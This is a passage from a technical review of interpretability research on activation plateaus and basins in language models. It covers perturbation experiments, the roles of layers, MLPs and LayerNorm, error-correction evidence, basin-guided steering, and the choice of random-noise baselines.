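where P is the point nearest to C on the line through A and B. Both α and β run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the slice includes some space around the three activations. At each point, the researchers wrote X into each of the three prompts in turn and measured how far the output moved from that prompt's normal output. They then coloured the point by mixing red, green and blue, with more red the closer the output was to A's, and likewise green for B and blue for C.

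In the untrained network, the colours blend smoothly. As training goes on, patches of solid colour form and the borders between them sharpen. In some slices, regions also appear to split in two. A commenter on Janiak and colleagues' announcement of the work suggested that predictions within a region become more alike, perhaps because the model learns to correct interference or other noise, while regions divide as the model learns subtler differences between prompts.

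The slices make this plausible but don't measure it. Each slice shows two of 4,096 dimensions, so a region that looks closed may connect to another through dimensions not shown. The colours are also scaled to the largest distance in each slice, so a few extreme points can make differences elsewhere look smaller. Counting the regions would require a way to search the whole space.

### Do the regions follow meaning?

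The final version of the paper, from November 2024, concludes that stable regions appear to align with semantic distinctions. The evidence better supports the more cautious wording of a workshop version, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, which says the regions "may correspond to semantic distinctions" and describes the experiments as preliminary.

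The hand-picked pairs suggest that the next token matters more than the meaning. One "dissimilar" pair ends in "call her" and "call him", which are very close in meaning, but the top prediction is "mom" after one and a full stop after the other. One "similar" pair ends in "pages of" and "pages in". The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, prompts that share a region in a small model could lie in separate regions in a large one.

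They also sorted pairs of book extracts by steepest slope in Qwen2-0.5B. Pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently shared a last token, and pairs above 10 had different last tokens. They present this as quantitative support for the link with meaning. But the extracts in one low-slope pair, which end in "Jockey to the" and "barely paid the", have almost nothing in common except their last word.

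A simpler explanation is that A and B were close together. After one layer, the residual stream at the last position is presumably still mostly that token's own embedding, so two extracts that end in "the" have similar activations there. A short path gives a nearly straight curve in any smooth network. A stronger test would compare pairs equally far apart after the first layer and check whether pairs with different next-token predictions have sharper boundaries between them.

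In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues examined Llama 3 8B Instruct along the direction that separates its average activation on harmful requests from its average on harmless ones. They found two basins along this direction, which are regions where the layers draw nearby activations closer together than in the surrounding space. Activations from refusals and from compliant responses fell into separate basins. Pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They also found basins for English, Chinese and Greek, with English covering a much larger range of angles than the other two.

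The researchers chose a direction that separates refusal from compliance, so we would expect the two kinds of response to lie at different places along it. The boundary between them and the change in behaviour when an activation crosses it are more informative. They are better evidence than the book extracts that some regions match a distinction people would recognise. But the researchers tested only a few distinctions, which they picked in advance, so it is still unclear whether most regions have any such interpretation.

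### Are the regions larger than polytopes?

Theorists had already divided activation space into polytopes, which are different from plateaus. A ReLU neuron is off when its input is negative and on when it is positive. As long as no neuron switches, a plain network of these neurons is a linear function of its input. All inputs that share one on/off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat faces. Within a polytope the output changes at a constant rate, which may be fast, whereas within a plateau it hardly changes. Crossing from one polytope to the next changes the slope of the output without making it jump.

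Janiak and colleagues argue that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. They compared the signs of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B at the two ends of an interpolation path. Each gate controls one MLP neuron. Hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign, while the output curve typically suggested a single boundary between stable regions. Qwen2's gates are smooth, so the model doesn't have exact polytopes, and a change of sign is a proxy for a neuron switching on or off. The researchers call the number of sign changes a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries along the path. It covers one of 24 layers and misses any gate that switches and then switches back.

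However, the count doesn't show where along the path the gates switched, which matters especially in the last layer. If the residual stream there changes little on each plateau and a lot at the boundary, most of the last layer's gates probably switch at the boundary too. The plateaus might then contain few polytopes, with most of them in the narrow zone between plateaus.

Shinkle and Heimersheim later measured where neurons switch on or off in GPT-2 Large. They counted a neuron as on when its output was positive, recorded how many neurons switched at each step of an interpolation, and divided that number by the distance the MLP's input had moved. The resulting density rose moderately at the plateau boundary in most layers, but did not rise for a pair of prompts without plateaus. So switches are more concentrated at the boundary, even after accounting for the faster movement there. Since the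 rise was only moderate, neurons must also switch within the plateaus.

The two measurements make it likely that a plateau spans many polytopes, but they don't establish how much larger it is. We can infer little about volume in hundreds of dimensions from a count along a line. A plateau's edges also depend on how much change a researcher chooses to ignore, whereas a polytope's edges are exact. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and that direct estimates of the size or number of regions would provide stronger support for the claim.

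### Gemma and the later replications

Janiak and colleagues mention similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", but give no details of the exception. Two years later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used Gemma-2-9B as their main example of a model with activation plateaus. They perturbed the residual stream at layer 2 and took the median response over 30 five-token prompts.

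Several differences in method could explain the disagreement. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations instead of interpolating between them. They also measured L2 distance at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer is known to behave atypically, whereas Janiak and colleagues measured after the last layer. The 2024 exception may also involve a different version of Gemma. We can't tell from either paper which of these differences matters, so the safest conclusion is that Gemma-2-9B has plateaus under the 2026 method.

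*Finding features in transformers*, a post from March 2026, had already compared perturbation curves in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. It uses the term "suppression region" for the stretch where the response stays weak. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim extended their work to six models in all, adding Mistral-7B-v0.3, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Their results are derived from plateau-breaking angles, but any curve that rises to a peak has such an angle, even if it rises in a straight line. Agreement on these results across the six models therefore doesn't show that each model's curve starts flat.

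Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the interpolation experiment in GPT-2 Large, using prompts that differed only in the last token. Some pairs produced plateaus separated by a sharp boundary, and others produced fairly straight curves. Their relative-distance measure, like d(α)/d(1), gives a straight diagonal for a linear map. They note that two outputs can have the same relative distance and still lie far apart. A flat stretch in their plots is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that the output stayed constant.

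Finlayson and colleagues provide a valuable check because they are a largely separate group, though one member, Lucius Bushnaq, had given feedback on the first plateau report. They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated the activation vector at constant length, along a circle through the directions of two activations, rather than moving it in a straight line. They ran each point on the circle through a few middle layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama, and measured how fast the output changed with the angle.

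Along the path between two real activations, the result moved slowly near each one and faster in between. Finlayson and colleagues call the fast stretch a velocity barrier, and it corresponds to a plateau boundary. Pairs of covariance-matched random activations had no such barrier and generally shared a basin. In a fresh sample of 128 pairs, barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect separation.

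This confirms, with a measure that doesn't involve the softmax, that sharp boundaries separate real activations. It agrees less well with the first plateau experiment, in which Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output changed immediately around covariance-matched random activations. In Finlayson and colleagues' models, such activations also lie in slow areas, and one cannot tell from the speed at a single activation whether it is real. Both findings may be correct, since the experiments differ in model, depth and measure. But in these larger models, real activations stand out because of the boundaries between them, not because their immediate surroundings are unusually flat.

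## Layer-by-layer evidence: where the flat regions come from

Perturbation scans show how far along a path the output changes, but not which parts of the network cause the change. Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for those parts in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They again interpolated between the activations of two prompts that differ only in their last token. Then they varied the layer at which they recorded, froze components, and repeated the experiment in a model without LayerNorm. Their evidence is the shapes of curves for example pairs of prompts, not averages over many prompts.

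### Sharpening from layer to layer

Shinkle and Heimersheim first interpolated near the bottom of the network and recorded the residual stream after every later layer. The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer making the two ends of the relative-distance curve a little flatter and the middle a little steeper.

They then recorded only after the last layer and moved the interpolation to later layers. The curves became gentler, which could mean that the early layers do most of the sharpening or that fewer layers were left to do it. To distinguish the two, they kept the number of layers between interpolation and recording fixed and slid this window up the network. Longer windows gave sharper curves. Windows in the early layers sharpened the curves more than windows of the same length higher up, but the late layers had a similar effect.

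So no single layer contains the threshold. The softmax at the output can't be its only source either, because the curves already have steps in the residual stream, before the model computes any probabilities.

A made-up example shows how weak each layer's contribution can be. Let r be the relative distance, and suppose every layer changes it to

rᵏ / (rᵏ + (1 − r)ᵏ), with k = 1.1.

This map leaves 0, ½ and 1 fixed and moves every other point slightly toward the nearer end. One layer moves a point from 0.40 to 0.39, a change that would be hard to see in a plot. Applying the map n times is the same as applying it once with exponent kⁿ, so ten layers move the point to 0.26 and twenty move it to 0.06. The slope at the midpoint is 2.6 after ten layers and 6.7 after twenty.

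Depth may therefore explain part of the trend with model size that Janiak and colleagues found in OLMo. The gradual build-up also differs from the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues, which rounds away small errors in a single step. A real network could still correct such errors in many small steps.

### Freezing attention and freezing MLPs

Both kinds of block contain nonlinear functions, and the softmax inside attention can produce a plateau by itself. An attention head scores every position it can attend to, and the softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Let z be the gap between one position's score and the combined score of all the others (the logarithm of their summed exponentials). The position's weight is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z rises steadily from −6 to 6 during an interpolation, the weight goes from 0.002 to 0.12 in the first third of the path, from 0.12 to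 0.88 in the middle third, and from 0.88 to 0.998 in the last. If the head's output followed this weight, it would have a plateau at each end of the path and a steep change between them.

The attention scores themselves are a second, smaller source of nonlinearity. Each score is the dot product of a query from the attending position and a key from the attended position. If we ignore normalisation, changing only the last token's activation changes its scores with earlier tokens linearly, because only the query changes, but changes its score with itself quadratically, because both the query and the key change.

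To test whether attention or MLP blocks produce the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced each attention block's output with its average over all interpolation steps. The blocks still contributed to the residual stream, but their contribution no longer varied along the path, so any remaining plateau had to come from something else. Freezing the attention blocks this way had a fairly small effect on the curves, while freezing the MLP blocks eliminated the plateaus.

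The attention result, which shows that plateaus can form when attention contributes only a constant, is more informative than the MLP result. The MLP result would be likely under almost any theory, because MLPs do most of a transformer's nonlinear processing at a single position. Without their response, the main remaining path is the residual connection, which carries the interpolated vector to later layers unchanged. The experiment links plateaus to the MLPs but doesn't show what in the MLPs' weights creates them.

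The design also greatly limits the effect attention can have, because only the last position changes and the keys and values at all earlier positions stay the same along the whole path. A perturbation at an earlier position could affect the final prediction only through attention, and attention heads might well show thresholds in that case.

Attention can also support a different kind of robustness. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained attention-only transformers to continue arithmetic sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. Although the models were trained only on clean sequences, they were still about 50% accurate with 40% of the positions corrupted. The intact numbers contain enough information to work out the answer, and attention can move that information to the position where it is needed. In Shinkle and Heimersheim's experiment, by contrast, the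 earlier tokens are identical in both prompts, so they can't indicate which last token is the right one. Robustness to damaged text and robustness to a perturbed activation may therefore have different causes.

### Removing LayerNorm

When Shinkle and Heimersheim froze attention, the LayerNorm before each MLP still worked as usual. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation (its only nonlinear step), and then scales and shifts the result by learned constants.

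Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, had already made versions of GPT-2 without that step. (Heimersheim is also an author of this paper.) They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number close to its average value. Doing this everywhere at once damaged the models irreparably, so they converted one normalisation at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. GPT-2 Large needed 600 training steps, after which its loss on held-out web text was 2.638, compared with 2.624 for a copy that kept LayerNorm and was fine-tuned for equally long. The loss rose more on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, from 2.532 in the original model to 2.750.

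Shinkle and Heimersheim found almost the same plateau curves in a GPT-2 Large model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm as in the ordinary model. GPT-2 Large can therefore produce plateaus without LayerNorm. LayerNorm may still contribute to plateaus in the ordinary model, because other parts of the modified model may have taken over its role during fine-tuning.

LayerNorm may steepen the plateau boundary somewhat, in addition to the effect of the MLPs. Shinkle and Heimersheim noticed that the residual stream gets shorter near the boundary, and a step of fixed size rotates a short vector more than a long one. If the stream is 20% shorter at the boundary, for example, the same small step produces a change about 25% larger after LayerNorm. No one has yet tested whether plateaus survive when attention is frozen and LayerNorm is absent in the same run.

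### Sensitivity at the boundary

If MLPs create the boundaries, their outputs should change fastest at the boundaries. Shinkle and Heimersheim checked this by computing the Jacobian of each MLP's outputs with respect to its inputs at every interpolation step. They summarised each Jacobian by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Squaring this norm and dividing by the number of input dimensions gives the average squared response to a random step of length one.

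The norm rose sharply around the plateau boundary, where the distance between successive points on the path also rose. The peak was broad in early layers and narrow in late ones. The interpolation points start out evenly spaced, but each layer moves them toward the two ends, so few are left near the boundary in later layers and the sensitive stretch appears narrower. This can narrow the peak even if late MLPs don't have sharper thresholds. The neuron switches described earlier also become denser at the boundary, which is consistent with this explanation.

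The Frobenius norm averages over all directions, although the path follows only one. An MLP could be very sensitive in directions the path never takes. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of each step instead, which would measure the MLP's response to the change made at that step.

Garg and Beck found related evidence in pretrained language models. They moved from the hidden state of a clean prompt toward that of its corrupted version, and predicted the change in the answer's logit from the slope at the start. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was accurate whether or not the model answered correctly. At the full distance, the error was about eight times as large for prompts the model got wrong as for those it got right. Failures therefore tend to involve a sharp bend along the path. But the error only measures departure from a straight line,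 so a small error doesn't show that a successful prompt stayed in a flat region.

An insensitive MLP does not fully explain a flat region, because the residual stream still carries the perturbation past the MLP. To remove a small perturbation δ, the MLP's output would have to change by about −δ, so that Mδ ≈ −δ, where M is the MLP's Jacobian.

But the relative-distance curve can become flat without any such removal. Suppose two endpoints are 50 units apart and a third point lies between them, 5 units from the first, so its relative distance is 0.1. If later layers stretch only the boundary region, the endpoints may become 500 units apart while the third point stays 5 units from the first. Its relative distance is then 0.01, so the curve looks much flatter even though no layer has corrected anything. Shinkle and Heimersheim's results are compatible with correction on the plateau, stretching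 at the boundary, or both.

### Do later layers cancel perturbations?

In some models, layers partly counteract what the layer just before them added to the residual stream. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vector that each layer adds with the vector that the next layer adds. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, these vectors tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They would be roughly perpendicular or point in similar directions if layers simply built on one another. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

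Patrawala and colleagues then rescaled one layer's contribution and measured the effect on the next layer. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the opposition is a response to that contribution rather than a coincidence of how the two layers usually behave. MLPs seem to produce most of the opposition. Their outputs oppose those of both the attention block just before them and the previous MLP, while the outputs of successive attention blocks reinforce each other.

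To see which directions a layer cancels, the researchers computed the Jacobian of the vector the whole layer adds and made it symmetric by averaging it with its transpose. Let v be a unit eigenvector of the resulting matrix, with eigenvalue μ. If the input changes slightly along v, the layer multiplies the change's component along v by 1 + μ. When μ is −1, the layer completely cancels that component, though it may also write something in other directions. The researchers then took the fifty directions that accounted for the most variance in the previous layer's contribution, at least 15% in total. One group of their eigenvalues lay near −1 and another near 0.5, so the layer was removing some components and strengthening others.

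Cancellation in fixed proportion would lower the whole response curve but leave it straight, so it would not produce a plateau. A threshold could arise if the correction had a limit, and Patrawala and colleagues found that it weakened once they amplified the previous layer's contribution beyond twice its normal size. But they found no systematic opposition in GPT-2, so this mechanism can't account for the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. At most, it contributes to plateaus in other model families.

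Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, studied whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can report changes to its own activations. They made these changes by adding vectors associated with concepts such as "betrayal", then compared the residual stream at each layer with that of an unperturbed run. Over successive layers, the cosine similarity between the two returned toward 1, and the projection of their difference onto the added vector decayed exponentially. The authors conclude that the network actively attenuates perturbations.

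The cosine between the perturbed and unperturbed streams is weak evidence that layers shrink a perturbation, because the residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. If a perpendicular perturbation of length 5 is added to a stream of length 10, the cosine is 0.89. If the stream then grows to length 40 and the perturbation stays the same, the cosine rises to 0.99.

The decaying projection is better evidence. On its own, the residual connection would preserve the projection indefinitely, so some block must be writing in the opposite direction. But the projection measures only one direction out of 4,096, so a perturbation can fade along its original direction while its effects spread into others.

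Other measurements suggest that this often happens. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models, perturbations that changed an activation's direction grew from 5.0 units to 123.8 by the final layer. Perturbations of the same initial size that changed only its length grew to 38.9. Part of this growth must occur because the activations themselves get longer through the layers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) accounts for this and still finds stretching in two small untrained Pythia models, though only along the direction that each layer stretches most.

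A fading perturbation doesn't lose all its information either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) perturbed one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and trained a linear classifier to identify which one from the activation at the end of the prompt, 24 layers later. The classifier was right 99.1% of the time. When the model was untrained, it was still right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% in a control with shuffled labels. These results show that attention can carry traces of a perturbation to other positions, where a measurement at the perturbed token would miss them. However, the perturbations were four times as long as a typical activation, far beyond the range of a plateau, so the results don't show what happens to small ones.

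Whether perturbations fade depends on the model. When *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) introduced typing errors into prompts, the difference from the clean run peaked early and shrank by the middle layers in some models, but kept growing toward the output in others. Within a model family, this growth was more pronounced in larger models. However, typing errors change the input itself, so it may be appropriate for a model to carry that difference forward. The size of a perturbation also matters. In *Subliminal Clocks* (2026), language models that generate text by gradual denoising largely compensated for a shift introduced at layer 6, but extreme shifts left a discrepancy in the deeper layers.

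*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) concludes from the exact Jacobians of each part of a transformer that attention and MLPs expand perturbations, while normalisation and residual connections limit this expansion. The finding is consistent with the account based on MLPs, although it may seem to contradict it, because a steep boundary requires MLPs to expand perturbations. Shinkle and Heimersheim claim that the expansion is concentrated in one part of the path, which an overall figure for a component could not show.

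### Basins around real activations

A relative-distance curve depends on the choice of two endpoints. Finlayson and colleagues instead start from a single activation x and measure how a block of layers deforms the space around it. They rotate x at constant length, as in the perturbation scans, but through a full circle γ(θ). The block f maps this circle to another closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). Norm growth, ‖η(θ)‖/‖x‖, is the factor by which the block lengthens the vector at angle θ. Expansion speed, ‖dη/dθ‖, is the rate at which the output moves as the angle increases. Where the speed is low, the block packs neighbouring points closer together than it does elsewhere on the circle. A block that changed nothing would have a norm growth of 1 and a speed of ‖x‖ everywhere.

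The researchers had tried straight lines but found them hard to use, because in models that normalise what each block adds, a very long vector comes out almost unchanged apart from a constant shift. The far ends of a line therefore contain little information.

In some experiments they also isolated the MLPs by deleting the text before the token, leaving only the marker that opens every sequence, so attention had almost no context to draw on. The resulting basins show that the deformation doesn't depend on information from the surrounding text, and norm growth looked similar with the text restored. However, they chose to isolate the MLPs partly because of Shinkle and Heimersheim's findings, and Heimersheim commented on a draft, so the basins are not independent evidence that MLPs are responsible.

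Most layers lengthened vectors near real activations only modestly, but lengthened those further round the circle much more. Finlayson and colleagues call the region of modest growth a basin. Many real activations lay on a slight rise in the middle of it. Speed was also low near the activation and peaked at about 90° on either side.

A linear block could not produce this combination. Differentiating γ advances it by 90°, so for a linear block the speed at any angle equals the length of η 90° further on. Modest growth at the activation and strong growth 90° away would then give high speed at the activation and low speed 90° away, but the researchers saw the reverse.

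They compared real activations with three kinds of synthetic ones. The simplest had random directions and realistic lengths, and didn't lie in a basin. Shuffled activations took each coordinate from a different real activation, which preserves each coordinate's mean and variance but breaks the relations between coordinates. The most realistic were the covariance-matched random activations used in the plateau experiments. Both the shuffled and the covariance-matched activations lay in a basin of modest growth, but usually without the slight rise in the middle.

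Norm growth at the activation itself was enough to separate real vectors from covariance-matched ones. At the best of the 13 to 15 layers reported for each model, the AUROC was 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B. These values overstate how well the test works at a layer chosen in advance. Near the top of Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was close to chance.

Many layers even shortened the synthetic vectors. This is surprising because two unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, so their sum would be longer than either one. If a layer adds c to x, the squared length becomes ‖x‖² + 2x·c + ‖c‖². This is smaller than ‖x‖² only if x·c is below −½‖c‖², so c must point partly against x. The layers must be responding to something in the synthetic vectors that real ones lack.

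### Drift toward natural behaviour

Finlayson and colleagues also inserted synthetic activations at different layers of Llama and recorded how fast their norms grew through the later layers. Averaged over 128 activations, the growth rate gradually approached that of real activations. Vectors in random directions first grew very fast, then hardly at all, and then settled toward the normal rate. When the researchers drew a new circle around such a vector at each layer, it entered a basin almost immediately. They also plotted the same test for OLMo and Qwen. They interpret the drift as error correction spread over many layers, in which the network moves unnatural activations back to regions it normally uses.

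The drift is more direct evidence for correction than a flat relative-distance curve, because it tracks one vector without a second endpoint. But norm growth is a single number, and quite different vectors can have the same value. Each layer also adds its own output to the stream, so after enough layers these additions may make up most of the vector. The vector could then behave normally even if the synthetic part were still there. Ruling this out would require showing that the synthetic part itself shrinks, or that the vector moves closer to some set of real activations.

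The velocity barriers described earlier separated real pairs from covariance-matched pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984, and from shuffled pairs with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.996. The barriers became distinctive only over several layers. Across a single layer, the speed curves of real and synthetic activations did not differ significantly, which is consistent with the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large.

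The researchers call the regions "attracting basins", but low speed does not quite establish attraction, because it shows only that one part of a circle is slower than another, not that points move toward a centre. Their maps of spheres through three random activations show the real activations in neighbouring slow regions, all within one hemisphere, with faster regions between them, but a network that mainly stretched the borders would produce similar maps.

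### Massive activations and neuron boundaries

One proposal for why ordinary activations resist small changes concerns a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest, which researchers call massive activations. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that they keep a network's inputs away from the points where neurons switch on or off. A ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b switches where w·x + b = 0, and the distance from x to that surface is

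|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

If one coordinate of x is very large and the neuron gives it enough weight, w·x is far from zero, so small changes to the other coordinates can't switch the neuron on or off.

To test this, they set the largest coordinates, the massive activations, to zero and counted the neuron boundaries that cut through a small neighbourhood of each input. In Pythia 160M, removing the top six raised the count from 2,483 to 3,256, while removing six random coordinates left it nearly unchanged at 2,518. They also perturbed the input embeddings to try to change the prediction. The share of predictions that stayed the same fell from 6.6% to 1.0% after removing the massive activations, but only to 6.1% after removing random coordinates. Removing the massive activations also halved the model's accuracy, so part of the lost robustness may come from general damage.

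Each of these boundaries marks where a single neuron switches, and Fahradyan and colleagues did not measure plateaus. Having fewer switches nearby makes the network closer to linear, but a linear response can still be steep. Their proof also leaves out attention and normalisation. In a transformer, a huge coordinate raises the number LayerNorm divides by, which shrinks every change to the other coordinates. That would weaken the response at all distances without creating a threshold.

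Massive activations are also unlikely to explain why real activations differ from covariance-matched ones. They vary little from input to input where they occur, so a synthetic vector with the right mean would have them too. Massive activations might help explain why both real and synthetic activations lie in slow regions in Finlayson and colleagues' models.

### Moving an activation from one basin to another

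If basins matter for behaviour, they should help predict the effects of steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. A vector that is too small might leave the activation in its original basin, and one that is too large might carry it past the intended basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. Their steering vector was the average layer 16 activation on Chinese Wikipedia minus the average on English Wikipedia.

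They compared several ways of choosing the steering strength. The simplest was to add the vector unscaled. Another was to tune a single strength on 1,000 English activations and use it everywhere. Their own adaptive method measures the speed curve for each activation and stops at the deepest minimum in the steering direction. If the only other minimum is in the opposite direction, which often means the model is already writing Chinese, the method doesn't steer. As an upper limit, they also used the model's actual output to search for the best strength for each activation.

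The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. Punctuation and other neutral tokens make up the rest. Each test set had 10,000 tokens of English text. FineWeb is a collection of web pages that was not used in the tuning.

| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | FineWeb: not Chinese | FineWeb: Chinese |
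|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector as it stands | 17.16 | 59.23 | 18.74 | 58.61 |
| One tuned strength | 11.18 | 68.07 | 8.18 | 74.81 |
| Adaptive | 10.55 | 69.10 | 6.61 | 77.94 |
| Best possible | 4.43 | 79.13 | 3.92 | 82.36 |

The paper's headline figures, 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones, are relative changes on FineWeb. In percentage points, the gains over the tuned strength are statistically significant but small: 1.6 and 3.1 on FineWeb, and 0.6 and 1.0 on Wikipedia. The adaptive method closes a little over a third of the gap in non-Chinese tokens between the tuned strength and the best possible one on FineWeb, and about a tenth on Wikipedia.

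The researchers calculate the speed curve from layers 16 to 19 alone, and it contains no direct information about language, but its minima still help predict which token the model will favour at the end. When they rotated single activations from English text along the steering direction, the output typically switched to Chinese as the activation passed from one basin into the next.

The comparison leaves open whether basins make the method work, because the only practical competitors it includes use the same strength for every activation. A rule that adjusts the strength without measuring speed, for example by moving each activation until its projection on the steering vector matches the Chinese average, might do equally well. Until someone tests such a rule, the result is stronger evidence that basins are a useful guide to steering than that they cause the change in output.

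### Which explanations fit

The layer-by-layer evidence counts most clearly against explanations that attribute plateaus to a single operation. Plateaus appear before the output softmax, and they persist with attention frozen and also without LayerNorm's division. The best remaining candidate is something that many MLPs learn to do together, which fits Janiak and colleagues' finding that untrained models lack sharp boundaries.

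Error correction for features in superposition and general robustness learned from varied text would both use MLPs, develop during training and act over many layers, so these results fit either explanation. Comparing networks that differ in how tightly they pack their features could tell the two apart, but none of these experiments did that.

Real activations could still lie on a curved surface. Synthetic vectors drift roughly as they would if layers moved activations back toward such a surface. The barriers between random pairs suggest separate regions instead, but unrelated activations could lie far apart on one surface, and the fast stretches could be where the circle leaves that surface. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, which may share a low-dimensional surface.

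Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim examined the superposition account's prediction about pure and mixed feature directions. Freezing an MLP or tracing a circle in a random direction cannot test this prediction, because neither experiment singles out a feature.

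## Comparisons with random noise: why the baseline is hard to choose

Whether a direction counts as sensitive depends on the baseline response it is compared with. Most researchers use the response to random directions as the baseline. But there are many ways to draw a random direction, and in GPT-2 small, changing the baseline has greatly weakened two striking results.

One of those results comes from *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions, one layer at a time, over two million tokens of text. Gurnee also moved each activation as far as its reconstruction had, but in an isotropic random direction, meaning that all directions were equally likely. The reconstructions raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves, depending on the layer, so the SAE's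 errors seemed unusually harmful for their size.

Several simple explanations for the gap failed. SAE reconstructions are often shorter than the original activations, but shortening the originals by the same amount hardly changed the output. The gap stayed above a factor of two when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so it was not just the result of errors at neighbouring tokens adding up in a way that independent noise does not. A few extreme tokens did not account for it either, because the whole distribution of KL values had shifted. The gap was smaller, at 0.9 to 1.7 times, for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads.

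One commenter who had worked on the theory of computation in superposition took the result as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. The commenter argued that error correction can remove a random vector because it is almost perpendicular to every direction that later layers read. An SAE's mistakes would fall on a few real features, so error correction would not remove them. Gurnee replied that this should put every reconstruction far outside the range of random perturbations. In a comparison with 500 random vectors per token, many reconstructions had fallen near the middle of the range, while others did far more damage. Gurnee had already listed a more mundane explanation, which was that isotropic noise might be a bad baseline because activations do not fill the space evenly.

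### Why isotropic noise is weak

For a small perturbation δ, the KL response is about ½ δᵀAδ, where the matrix A combines the Jacobian of the later layers with the curvature of the softmax. An isotropic perturbation of length ε has an average square of ε²/d along each of the d axes, and its components along different axes are uncorrelated. The expected response is therefore

E[KL] ≈ ½ ε² · tr(A)/d

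where tr(A), the trace, is the sum of A's eigenvalues. Isotropic noise thus measures the plain average of the model's sensitivity over all dimensions.

Noise with mean zero and covariance Σ has an expected squared length of tr(Σ), and the expected value of δᵀAδ is tr(AΣ). If we scale the noise so that its average squared length is ε², the response becomes

E[KL] ≈ ½ ε² · tr(AΣ)/tr(Σ).

This is also an average of sensitivities, but it weights each principal axis of Σ by its variance. The two averages are equal if sensitivity and variance are uncorrelated across the axes. If the model is more sensitive along the axes where its activations vary most, covariance-matched noise has the larger effect.

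An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 50 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance, and the model's sensitivity is 10 in those dimensions and 1 in the rest. The average sensitivity is then (50 × 10 + 718 × 1)/768, or 1.6, for isotropic noise and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1, or 9.1, for covariance-matched noise. Isotropic noise puts only 6.5% of its squared length into the 50 important dimensions, so it would have to be 2.4 times as long as covariance-matched noise to produce the same KL.

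Even a smaller difference in sensitivity could account for Gurnee's result. If SAE errors were spread over the space in the same way as activations, the 50 dimensions would need to be only 2.6 to 6.8 times as sensitive as the others to give ratios of 2.2 to 4.5. Gurnee imagined a space of 1,000 dimensions in which activations use 500 and the model is mostly insensitive to the other 500. Under the formula, confining noise to the first 500 would double its effect, which is enough to explain the result in the layers with the smallest gap but not in the rest.

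High variance does not guarantee high sensitivity, though. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the angle between the axes along which activations vary most and the unembedding direction of the token the model was about to predict. In ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged 84° to 87°, depending on the set of prompts. Pushing an activation along a high-variance axis therefore has little direct effect on that token's score. Yet disrupting the highest-variance directions changed the generated text immediately, while disrupting the directions with the next-highest variance changed it only some tokens later. The highest-variance directions seem to affect the output mainly through later layers, and A includes this indirect effect.

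A few extreme activations can also dominate Σ. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single axis held 96% of the variance in one vision model, where the longest activation was 57 times the median length. In a version trained without such outliers, the share was 4%. Noise matched to the first model's covariance would move activations almost entirely along one axis. Language models have massive activations too, so researchers should check how the variance is distributed before relying on this noise.

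### A random direction that removes the original

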